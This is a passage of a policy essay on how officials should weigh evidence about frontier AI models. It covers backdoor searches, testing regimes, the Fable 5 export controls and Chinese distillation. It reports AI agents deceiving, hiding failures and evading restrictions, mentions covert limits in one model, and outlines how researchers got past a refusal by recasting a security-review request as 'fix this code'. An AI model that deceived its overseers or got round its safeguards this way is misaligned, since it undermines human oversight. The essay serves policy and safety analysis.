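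Evidence that a model has no hidden trigger would have to come from a search that would probably find one if it existed. Researchers can measure how well a search works by planting triggers in other models and counting how many it finds. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model contains a hidden trigger. If a method that finds 90% of planted triggers finds none in this model, the probability falls to about 1%. If the method finds only 20% of planted triggers, the probability falls only to about 8%. An intelligence service might hide a trigger better than the researchers did, in which case the reduction would be smaller.

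The claim that Chinese models differ also requires a comparison with American ones. The Straits Times reports that Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents using Chinese models. These are evidence of bad behaviour, but poor evidence that testing fails to detect it, because the researchers found it by testing. They also do not show that Chinese models differ unless American models did better on the same tests. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, and researchers discovered covert limits in Anthropic's Fable 5, which shows that an American model can also have behaviour its developer has not disclosed.

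The House report has a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence. Officials with access to it could check whether it describes a specific behaviour that someone has reproduced, or only gives reasons to suspect one.

Companies can take some precautions without settling the question. Uren reports that the delivery company DoorDash treats everything a model produces as untrusted and surrounds it with overlapping guardrails, which would limit the damage from a hidden trigger in any country's model. DoorDash also checks model files against cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. This catches tampering that happens after the developer publishes the model, but not a flaw the developer put in it.

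Nvidia and its co-signatories made a similar claim, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. A developer's internal records would support this claim if they showed serious failures that outside testers had missed. Finding few such failures would count against it, provided that the developer had looked for them and did not choose which records the reviewers saw.

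## Who runs the tests and who must supply the evidence

Officials who read a test result also need to know who produced it, because the people who choose the tasks, run the model and decide what to publish often work for an organisation with an interest in the result.

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay in a Yale law journal, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that build and sell AI also help design and promote the tests of it. A company can use the same score to advertise a model and to argue that no law is needed. Abdu and Jacobs object to treating these tests as technical standards. Experts develop a technical standard by agreement, and a recognised professional body typically approves it, whereas anyone can publish a benchmark.

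Companies do not design every test, though. Neither Anthropic nor Moonshot chose the tasks in ExploitBench, which came from Carnegie Mellon.

### Four kinds of tester

The California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommends that governments draw on companies' expertise but have third parties verify what the companies report. The value of that verification depends on the third party. The table compares the developer with three kinds of outsider.

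| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, including training records | Knows the model best | None | Complete, including freedom to withhold |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract allows | Often high in one specialty | Depends on who chooses and pays | May need the client's consent |
| Independent researcher | Full for open weights, a customer's access for closed models | Varies, often with little computing power | Usually high, depending on funders | High, though a developer can close accounts |
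| Government institute | Early access by agreement or law, plus classified information | High, but staff are few | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Subject to superiors and secrecy rules |

A contractor can test competently and still contribute to a misleading public record, because the client may decide which reports to release. Suppose a model is dangerous and each contractor has a 20% chance of missing the danger. A developer that hires four contractors who work independently has a 59% chance of receiving at least one reassuring report (1 − 0.8^4), and it could publish only that one. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to register every outside test before it starts.

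Contractors are about to become more important in the United States. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that includes audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December. A company can replace an auditor it hires, so the audits will be more credible if the auditor can publish its findings without permission and the company must publicly explain any dismissal.

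Government institutes have no product to sell, but they answer to politicians. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it called "pro-innovation, pro-science". In 2026 President Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* shows that by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

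New names are not evidence that anyone changed a test result. Knowing whether the institute publishes findings its government dislikes would be more informative. The Kimi K3 report is ambiguous evidence of this, because its result was unhelpful to officials who wanted to ban Chinese models but welcome to anyone who wanted to show an American lead. UK AISI also signed the report, which gives some protection because ministers in one country would find it hard to alter a finding that testers in another had to sign.

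### What a report must disclose

An outsider can use an interested party's test if the report gives enough detail to reveal its faults. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they expect that the standard could easily extend to cyberattacks. Most of the following items come from it, and the computing budget comes from another checklist that they cite:

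- the exact version of the model, because a result for an early version may not hold for the one on sale
- the elicitation, including the prompts, tools and any extra training
- the computing budget, including how many tokens and attempts the model had
- which safeguards were on, because a model that looks harmless behind its filters may be dangerous once someone gets round them
- the human baseline, including who the people were and how the testers got their best performance
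- the threshold, meaning the result that would establish or rule out the dangerous ability, set before the test

Publishing the danger threshold before the test is especially important when the tester has an interest in the outcome. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks. If no threshold had been published, a developer could announce afterwards that danger starts at 50, and a competitor could announce that it starts at 40.

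McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state how much time they allowed before release for interpreting the results. A team that receives an alarming score the day before a launch will find it hard to stop. If publishing a detail could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

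Several of STREAM's designers work at METR and SecureBio, which test AI models and so have some stake in the demand for outside checks. But readers can judge each item on the list without trusting the designers. A more serious limitation is that STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by fully describing a poor test. Outsiders would then at least be able to see what was wrong with the test.

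Few published results come with this much detail. Evaluation Cards, a public database of results for thousands of models, has complete documentation of the test setup for only about 3% of its scores. The other scores may still be accurate, but an outsider repeating one of those tests would have to guess part of the setup. The database covers tests of every kind, so the share could be higher or lower for tests of dangerous abilities. The database also separates developers' own results from outsiders'. Outsiders had produced 69% of the results for one leading model, but in some categories every result came from the developer.

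### What happens if nobody supplies the evidence

Laws on testing differ in who must supply evidence and in who loses if none is supplied. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and security creates a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The Treasury and two security agencies use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models are powerful enough, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order expressly creates no power to license models or clear them in advance, so a developer that offers no evidence may still release its model. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared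 in September.

Developers have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's pathway, as S&P Global (2026) reported. At the government's request, OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the administration approved. The threat of restrictions encourages cooperation, but it doesn't specify what evidence would satisfy officials.

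The proposed American AI Security Act would make access compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their most powerful models and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could extend this by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government did not finish in time. In mid-November the bill was before two House committees. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

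The deadline protects developers from an agency that stalls, but if the agency is short of staff, some models could be released before their reviews are finished. Suppose the NSA has three teams and each review takes one team 45 days. The teams can complete about 24 reviews a year. If developers submit 30 models in a year, counting substantial modifications, about six will be released without a finished review.

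European law puts more of the burden on the developer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules cover foreign companies that put a model on the European market. The Act's exemptions for open models do not apply to models classed as posing systemic risk.

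A regulator can learn little from even a compulsory assessment if the developer chooses the method. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the European code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts do not agree on what qualifies. A developer could therefore use a method that tends to give low estimates and still claim to have complied.

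| Legal instrument | Who supplies the evidence | What happens if none comes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June | Developers, if they choose | The developer may release the model | In force |
| American AI Security Act | Developers give access and the NSA evaluates | Release may proceed if the NSA misses its deadline | In committee in mid-November |
| EU AI Act | Developers, with tests by the Commission if it wishes | Fines, possibly restriction or withdrawal | Enforceable since August |
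| US export control letter | Officials need publish nothing, and the developer has to satisfy them | The restriction stays | Used on Anthropic in June, then withdrawn |

Casper and colleagues propose a wider set of duties, with 15 measures to help governments gather evidence. Governments would set up AI institutes and register models. Developers would document each model's basic specifications, computing use, security measures and shutdown procedures, as well as their plans for reducing risk. They would assess risks themselves, allow independent assessments, and report incidents and what they learn from monitoring models after release. The remaining measures are making documentation available to regulators, letting courts compare one developer's documentation with that of its peers, labelling AI-generated content, and protecting whistleblowers.

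Whistleblower protection may be the most useful of these measures when a developer has kept quiet about damaging test results, because a regulator cannot demand a report it doesn't know exists. Several of the other measures depend on what the developer chooses to write down.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while only a few trusted partners received Mythos. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains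 that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone.

Lutnick justified the restrictions by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The regulation he cited covers such users in a defined set of countries, but his restrictions applied to all foreign nationals, including Canadians and Britons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, and questions whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

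Anthropic says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took concerns to senior officials that week (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*). Kessler would not confirm this. He told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI handles assessments. He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

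Both accounts could be true, since Amazon's report may have prompted an evaluation. If so, the evaluation was quick. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, relaying Politico, says Amazon raised its concerns on Thursday 11 June, and Lutnick's letter arrived the next afternoon.

Amazon has conflicting interests. *Investor and Informant*, a newsletter article by aicentral, describes the company as Anthropic's largest investor, its main cloud provider and a seller of competing models. A warning that could damage Amazon's investment looks like a statement against interest, but the same warning could help its other products. Amazon's motive would matter less if outsiders could examine the finding.

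### How much of the evidence is public

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Neither Amazon's paper nor the government's evaluation was public, so outsiders have learned about the bypass mostly from Anthropic and people who had seen the findings.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic sent her the paper and that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. The researchers asked Fable to review programs with known or deliberately planted flaws for security issues, but it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work.

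Anthropic chose her as a reader, which is a reason for caution, but her account includes details that Amazon could easily contradict if they were wrong. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) also reports, citing people familiar with Amazon's concerns, that those concerns centred on proofs of concept, which are short programs that show a flaw can be exploited. Defenders use these programs to understand and repair flaws, and attackers can start from the same code.

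On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the technique had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. On 30 June the company acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said that every other model it tried could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

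The comparison is useful evidence that those outputs added little to what attackers could already get. It is much weaker evidence about what the bypass could do with harder targets. If the flaws in Amazon's test were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, whether or not the same request could also unlock Fable's strongest abilities. A better test would apply the bypass to flaws that Mythos 5 can exploit and other models cannot. According to CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government's position is that the bypass did give Fable Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its post does not describe a test on harder targets.

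The post also falls short of the reporting standard described above. It names the comparison models, but doesn't give the prompts or the number of attempts. It says that a new filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but not how many cases Anthropic tried. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and the post does not say when CAISI formed it. If CAISI already thought this of the old safeguards before 12 June, it would be odd to base the order on its findings.

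Officials may also have had intelligence that Anthropic never saw. Financial Express, citing Semafor, reports that they suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the missing material. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) requests the factual basis for the order, the technical evaluations behind it, the names of the people who prepared them, and any results showing whether other models had the same ability. These were the right questions, but Kessler answered few of them in public testimony to the House a month later.

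Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos again on 26 June and withdrew all the controls four days later. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had added the filter and promised to work with the government on standards for future models. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about the original danger, because officials would probably have lifted the controls whether Anthropic had fixed a serious problem or they had realised the problem was minor.

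The public record shows who imposed the restriction and what probably prompted it, but not whether Fable posed a risk that other available models did not. A brief suspension needs less evidence than a permanent ban, but this one left all customers without Fable for almost three weeks and cyber defenders without Mythos for at least two. Once Anthropic had blocked the technique, the government had less reason to keep its evaluation secret.

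### The cost of testing, secrecy and the shortage of testers

Testing costs a small developer proportionately more than a large one. Lawmakers can limit the burden by covering only the most capable models and having the government run the tests, as the American AI Security Act would. Exempting companies with low revenue is less reliable, since a small company can release a very capable model by building on someone else's weights. A threshold based on capability avoids that problem, but if the tests behind it are classified, as they are under the June order, a developer may not know in advance whether its model exceeds it. Good reporting is less of a burden than testing, since STREAM comes with a three-page template and a competent tester already has most of the information it requires.

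Officials sometimes need secrecy because a published bypass could help attackers, but they can disclose what they tested without revealing the method. In June CAISI could have stated which models it had tried Amazon's technique on, how many times, and whether Fable did anything the others could not. If those details would have revealed intelligence sources, officials could have shared them in the classified discussion that the members who wrote to Lutnick had offered to join. Officials who refuse both public and classified disclosure are asking for trust that they would not give a company.

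Companies are also writing the rules for judging a bypass. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic relied on the first when it defended Fable in June. The companies whose models the scale will judge should not set its thresholds alone.

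Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But capacity depends on more than hours. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards before release. Amazon reported its bypass of the safeguards to officials two days after the launch. The earlier testers may have seen the same behaviour and thought it harmless, or they may have missed it. If they missed it, adding testers with different methods might help more than giving the same ones more time.

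A government with too few testers also has to choose which models to test first. Anthropic added a filter to Fable within three weeks of learning about the bypass, but Moonshot cannot add one to copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. A test completed before the weights are released is therefore more useful than one completed afterwards.

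## Evidence for claims about competition

Better tests would help officials estimate the damage that a model like Kimi K3 could do. They also need to estimate C, the harm from a needless restriction, much of which depends on competition. Nvidia claims that restrictions would stifle competition, and Sacks claims that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Nobody can check either claim until Nvidia and Sacks say who competes with whom and what the rules would change.

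### Breaking a competition claim into parts

The table does this for the claim that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would harm competition in the United States.

| Part of the claim | What officials should ask | Where they could find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Do downloadable models compete with closed ones? | Buyers' reactions to past price changes |
| Substitutes | What would a company using Kimi K3 switch to? | Companies' internal comparisons of models |
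| Exclusion | Which sellers lose customers, and which buyers lose a supplier? | The text of the rule, usage records |
| Price, quality and entry | Would other developers charge more, or would new ones appear? | Prices after similar events, investors' plans |
| Comparison | Is the alternative no rule at all, or a narrower rule? | The options officials are considering |

Competition authorities often define a market by asking whether a single company that controlled every product in it could profitably raise prices by 5%. Suppose one company sold all access to open-weight models and kept 45 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers. A 5% price increase would raise that to 50 cents on the same sale, so the company would gain unless it lost more than 10% of its sales (5 / 50). If it would lose more than that to closed models, open-weight and closed models belong to one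 market, and a ban on Chinese open-weight models would leave buyers with alternatives they consider close. If it would lose less, open-weight models are a separate market, and the ban would remove that market's leading suppliers.

Capability tests help to identify substitutes, but they cannot show how buyers would respond. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Kimi K3 scored 57, three points behind the best closed American model, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen benchmarks. Despite the close scores, a buyer might refuse to switch in either direction. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, which it could download, unlike a closed model. Another company might refuse to use Chinese software however well it scored.

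The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June was a natural experiment. For almost three weeks its customers had to use something else, and their records would show where they went. The more of their spending moved to open models rather than to OpenAI and Google, the more pressure open models put on Anthropic's prices. Economists measure this with the diversion ratio, the share of one product's lost sales that goes to another. A short interruption probably understates diversion to open models, because few companies would set up their own servers to cover a gap of a few weeks.

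Start-ups have supplied some evidence about who a ban would exclude. On 22 July the investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed their own letter, arguing that denying start-ups models available abroad would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents" and raise their costs. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that the letter cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, which found that nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. This use alone doesn't establish that a ban would harm them, because a founder who could quickly replace a Chinese model with an American one would lose little. Founders who rely on open models may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

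The chairmen of the two House committees made the opposite claim when they opened their inquiry. Garbarino said China was using cheap models to weaken trusted American alternatives, as quoted in Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. Both claims could be true, since a ban could immediately raise prices for start-ups and later give American developers of open models a better chance to grow. Officials would then have to weigh a fairly certain cost now against an uncertain gain in a few years.

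### How competition authorities treat companies' evidence

A company that wants to buy a competitor has to make claims much like those in the open letter, and American competition agencies have long experience of assessing them. The Justice Department's *Sources of Evidence*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, explains that the agencies give more weight to evidence created in the normal course of business than to evidence created after the company began to expect a review. They give less weight to a company's predictions that a deal will do no harm, even if employees made them in the normal course of business. When the Federal Trade Commission challenged Whole Foods' purchase of a rival grocer in 2007, it cited an email in which the chief executive had told his board, which he had no reason to mislead on this point, that the deal would avoid "nasty price wars".

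Merging companies can argue that their deal would cut costs or improve products, but the guidelines set conditions. The companies must show that the benefit requires the merger. Officials must be able to verify the benefit with reliable methods that do not depend on the companies' own predictions. The benefit must also prevent a loss of competition in the market concerned, so savings that the merged company would keep do not count.

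The 2023 Merger Guidelines do not bind courts or the officials who were considering restrictions on AI. The Trump administration's antitrust officials kept the guidelines in 2025. However, Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) notes that judges used to find such guidelines persuasive partly because they reflected a consensus, whereas leaders from one party wrote the 2023 edition. That objection applies less to the conditions described here, because the 2010 edition contained similar ones.

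Nvidia and its co-signatories wrote that open weights lower costs and distribute the benefits of AI broadly. By the agencies' standards, their letter is advocacy prepared for the dispute, and it contains no price data. Officials could apply the merger conditions to its claims, starting with whether the savings come from open weights. The signatories recommend keeping frontier models for the hardest problems and using smaller, specialised models elsewhere. Much of the saving would come from using a smaller model, and closed developers sell small, cheap models too. The proper comparison is between an open model and a closed model that does the same job equally well.

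The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes how open weights could lower prices. Any company with servers can sell access to a published model, as Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms such as Together AI and Fireworks do, and competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Officials could check this by comparing what different hosts charge for the same model with what it costs to run. The developer of a closed model decides how many companies may sell it, so its price need not fall in this way.

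The claim that the benefits spread broadly is harder to verify. If Airbnb saves money on customer service, travellers benefit only if it lowers its fees or gives better help. Dille reports that the Business Software Alliance similarly claimed in December that companies in many sectors benefit from lower AI costs. The Alliance could support this with data on its members' spending before and after they adopted open models, and on what they then charged customers.

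Some statements that buyers made before anyone was investigating them are better evidence. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Alibaba's Qwen model "fast and cheap" before the inquiry began, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). The chairmen accepted in a July letter to DoorDash that Chinese models can offer lower costs and an alternative to a small number of closed suppliers, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement. This concession is stronger evidence than the open letter because it weakens the case for the restrictions that the chairmen went on to propose.

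The most useful documents on price are probably the closed developers' internal records. If managers at Anthropic or OpenAI discussed cutting prices because Kimi K3 had appeared, that would be strong evidence that open models restrain what closed developers charge. If they never mentioned Kimi K3 when setting prices, the letter's claim about rivalry would look weaker.

### What the House committees found about the market

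The two House committees collected some evidence of this kind. Over seven months they questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and obtained written responses and internal evaluation records, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. All three companies said they chose models for performance, cost, response time and flexibility, and that Chinese open models were competitive on each. Airbnb complained of the "limited flexibility" of closed models. The companies had a motive to defend choices that Congress was criticising, so their internal records are better evidence than their answers, especially any records that predate the first letters in April.

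Three companies are too few to show how common such choices are. The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere because both were already known to use Chinese models. Companies that had tried Chinese models and rejected them, or had never considered them, might give different reasons for their choices.

The committees relied partly on data from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many different models, to gauge the size of the market. Uren reports in Lawfare that 60% of the token requests OpenRouter received from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because it omits companies that run a model on their own servers.

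OpenRouter's records also exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers use a routing service largely to switch between models, so they are probably more willing than most buyers to try a cheap new one. The 60% could therefore be too high or too low for the whole American market, and we cannot tell which from these records alone.

The figure is also a share of tokens, not of spending. If every open model cost a thirtieth as much per token as every closed one, 60% of the tokens would account for less than 5% of the spending (60 / (60 + 40 × 30)). If the open models cost a fifth as much, they would account for about 23% of it. Rogin and Frankel report that customers often use Chinese models for large batches of work and for agents that call a model repeatedly, which consume many tokens. A regulator who wants to know whether closed developers are losing revenue should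 ask for spending data.

The growth in OpenRouter's figures is better evidence than their level, because the bias in who uses the service probably changes more slowly than market shares do. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open models' share of all tokens on the service peaked at nearly 30% in 2025, and that Chinese developers' share passed 45% by April 2026. Rogin and Frankel put Chinese models at close to 60% worldwide, whereas the committees' 60% measures American requests to open models of any nationality. Download figures are less dramatic. Chinese open models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026 and American ones for 36.5%, though a download does not show whether anybody used the model.

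The committees' best-known price figure has similar limits. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when bought through the developer's own service, but that is the widest gap, and a typical buyer may face a much smaller one. Buyers also care about the cost of a finished task. Suppose an American model costs 30 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while a Chinese model costs a thirtieth as much per token, uses three times as many tokens, and succeeds 60% of the time. Each attempt with the Chinese model then costs 3 cents. If the buyer repeats failed attempts, each success costs 33 cents with the American model and 5 cents with the Chinese one, a gap of about seven times instead of 30. If an employee also has to spend a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, the American model becomes cheaper, at $1.44 per success compared with $1.72.

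These numbers are invented, but officials could ask the three companies for the real ones. Uren adds that the committees did not evaluate the cost of running a model privately. Even if the weights are free, the buyer pays for chips, electricity and engineers. A very large price gap also makes it less likely that buyers consider the two kinds of model interchangeable, since few would pay 30 times more for something they could get elsewhere.

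Uren criticised the report's account of the dangers as vague, but accepted its main conclusion about the market. He thought the bigger risk was that American developers could not compete with models that are good enough and far cheaper. He also wrote that hampering Chinese laboratories had not worked as hoped, and that American open models were not as good as Chinese ones. He thought the committees' best idea was a national programme to build American open models. His claim about quality is easy to test, but his prediction that China could win on price depends on why Chinese models are cheap and whether they will stay cheap.

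The committees say that leading Chinese developers are losing large sums and depend on state funds and subsidised computing. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition. American courts accept a claim of predatory pricing only if the seller charges less than its costs and has a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later through higher prices. Officials can partly check the first condition by looking at what American hosts charge for access to Chinese models. If one such host, Fireworks, can sell access to a model almost as cheaply as its developer does and still make money, the low price of running that model does not depend on support from Beijing, though the developer's training costs might still have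 been subsidised.

Recovering the losses would be difficult with models already published, because other hosts could keep offering them at the old price, but easier with new versions. The committees point out that some recent licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found it uncertain whether Chinese developers' business models would last. Today's prices are therefore a poor guide to prices in 2030, which could be higher or lower.

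More complete data may come from a rule the administration was considering in November, which would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. According to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*, the aim was to discourage that use without new restrictions. Disclosure would also let officials count private use, although companies that stopped using the models to avoid publicity would distort the count. Cursor told the committees that it was thinking of dropping Chinese models. Its owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models, so Cursor's decision would be weak evidence of what an independent buyer would do.

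### Whether Moonshot distilled American models, and whether it matters

The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to distillation, which could let Chinese developers undercut the American firms whose models they copied. Officials need to establish separately whether Moonshot distilled American models, how much of Kimi's ability this explains, and whether the distillation was unlawful, because evidence on one point often has little bearing on the others.

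The most detailed public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic linked Moonshot to more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. It attributed another 13 million to MiniMax, also a Chinese developer, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The company says it identified Moonshot by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the requests concentrated on coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision. It says Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

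Anthropic benefits from this accusation of distillation, but the accusation is specific enough for an outside auditor to check. The auditor would need the logs, because the post gives only totals and one approximate example of a prompt. The auditor could also test Anthropic's method on accounts whose owners are known, to measure how often it identifies the wrong customer. Such errors are a concern because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the proxy services that resold access mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

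Even if Anthropic's count is exact, it doesn't confirm Kratsios's July allegation that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3, because Anthropic published the count more than three months before it released Fable. After Fable's release, Moonshot had little time to use it before Kimi K3 appeared, but developers can add training data late in a model's development, so the timing doesn't rule out the allegation.

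The White House has not published its evidence about Fable. The chairmen summarised Kratsios's statement in July as claiming that Moonshot "may have" operated a covert distillation platform. By November they were writing that federal investigations had found that major Chinese developers harvested American models' outputs. The National Security Agency and two other agencies had warned in September about industrial-scale distillation, which may explain the firmer language. But Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same records. If they did, their warning and Anthropic's post are not independent findings.

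OpenAI separately told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. This supports the claim that Chinese developers distill American models, but it is not evidence about Moonshot. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had done so, but this is also weak evidence because the ministry would probably have denied it whether or not it was true. Moonshot could better support its case by letting an auditor see where its training data came from.

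The public evidence makes it likely that people connected to Moonshot queried Claude on a large scale before February, but there is much less evidence on how far that explains what Kimi can do. Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but did not say how large that part was. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 3.4 million exchanges would contain about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token training set. That percentage could understate their effect, because developers use small amounts of carefully chosen data in the last stages of training, where a good example may matter far more than a page from the internet.

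There is also evidence for explanations other than distillation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) credits Chinese laboratories with advances in model design and training that the whole industry now uses. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how Moonshot built one Kimi model to store its weights at low numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips it was not allowed to obtain. If those chips contributed to Kimi K3's ability, distillation would explain less of it.

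The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's scores support the accusation that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. The model came close to American ones on general benchmarks but did much worse at building exploits, as one might expect if it had learned from Claude, because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks. But Moonshot might simply have worked harder on ordinary programming, which more customers pay for. And in September, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, although Anthropic had given only selected defenders access to that model. Chinese developers evidently can acquire that skill without distilling the public version of Claude.

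Researchers could get a better answer by training two copies of an older open model, one on a few million answers from a stronger model and the other on the same amount of other good data, and comparing them. Moonshot could do this with its actual training data. The result that matters for competition is how many months later Kimi K3 would have been ready, or how many more dollars it would have cost, without distillation.

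Whether the conduct was unlawful depends mostly on how Moonshot obtained the answers. Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate, and the House committees made the same distinction by singling out false accounts, proxy networks and broken terms of service. If Anthropic's account is right, it probably has a claim for breach of contract, though it would struggle to collect damages from a company in Beijing. American trade-secret law permits reverse engineering but not misrepresentation, so a trade-secret case might depend on the false accounts. Copyright would probably help less, because American law protects only works with a human author.

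A finding that Moonshot broke the law would justify penalizing it, but wouldn't establish that the cheaper model had harmed competition, since buyers gained from the lower price. The chairmen argue that extraction undercuts the billions that American companies invest in research, as reported in IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*. To support this, they would need evidence that those companies had cut or delayed research because they expected others to copy the results.

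### A justified safety rule that favours its proposer

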